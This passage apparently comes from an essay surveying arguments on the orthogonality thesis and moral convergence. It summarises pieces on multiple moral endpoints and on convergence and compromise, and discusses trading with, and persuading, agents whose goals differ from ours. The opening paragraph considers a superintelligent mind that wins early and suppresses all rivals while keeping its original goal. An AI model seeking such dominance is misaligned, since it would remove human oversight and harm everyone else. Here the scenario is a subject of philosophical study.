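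The essay says the strongest objection to its view is a mind that wins early and then suppresses all rivals, because selection might never remove that mind's goal. It replies that even a sole ruler would have to keep thinking hard to stay in power. That is true, but thinking hard doesn't require a change of goal. The essay also names evidence that would count against its view, such as capable systems that keep their original goals through major changes in how they understand the world.

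*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, also from April 2026, defines a moral endpoint as a position from which no further progress is possible by its own standards. Experience rules out some positions because people who pay attention abandon policies that fail. For example, the Chinese government has urged Cuba to adopt market reforms. But several positions may survive this process.

The essay illustrates this with a debate in Chinese philosophy. The Confucian Xunzi thought people are naturally bad, so they should be improved with traditional rites. The opposing view, which the essay loosely calls Taoist, is that people are naturally good, so they should be left alone. A superintelligent Confucian and a superintelligent Taoist might each examine their own outlook and decide to keep it, the Confucian because she most values perfection and the Taoist because he most values self-expression.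 Similarly, someone who cares only about preventing suffering could consistently want a universe without life, while someone who values joy wants one full of life.

One commenter thought this still made moral progress sound too unified. They saw progress as mostly adaptation to material circumstances, as when societies grow rich enough to do without slavery, so it could have countless endpoints. Another commenter doubted that the combinations of beliefs the essay rejects, such as that people are bad and that rites are useless, are incoherent. If either objection is right, a single shared endpoint is less likely.

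Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether future people will converge on the right moral view and also be motivated to act on it. It argues that we shouldn't expect this even under reasonably good conditions, and that neither present agreement nor past moral progress justifies optimism. The point about motivation applies to aliens too, since a species could agree with us about what is right and still not care.

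### Arguments that use the listener's own goals

Parties with different goals can still benefit from trade, sometimes because their goals differ. Suppose the asteroid fleet wants iron and we want water. If we hold a metal asteroid and the fleet holds an icy one, both sides gain by exchanging them. We would have to convince the fleet that our asteroid contains iron, but not that iron is a bad thing to want or that human welfare matters.

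In an example from Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an alien offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many, although we don't value paperclips for themselves. An adviser can reason about the means to a goal without sharing it, so an argument of the form "if you want this, do that" needs no common values. The listener has to understand the argument, believe its factual premises and want the result.

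Such an argument can change much of what a mind wants, because most everyday goals are instrumental. In a related distinction, *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* says that Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" seems strong for a mind's final goal but weak for the process of pursuing it. If we show the fleet that its planned route leads to a collision, it will want a different route. We could also show a listener that two of its aims conflict and leave it to decide which matters more.

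We first need some idea of what the listener wants, and Gewirth's early steps help here even if the later ones fail. Almost any agent needs to stay able to act, whatever its purposes, so a warning about a danger to that ability is a good first guess at something a stranger would value. Exceptions include a creature whose only aim is a single act that destroys it. A listener who suspects that our goals oppose its own may also expect us to lie, so a prediction it can check for itself is a better opening than advice it has to trust.

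If the listener wants something that would destroy us, we may have no argument against its goal. We can still try to show that it would get less of what it wants by attacking us than by leaving us alone. That will work only if the claim is true or we can persuade the listener that it is.
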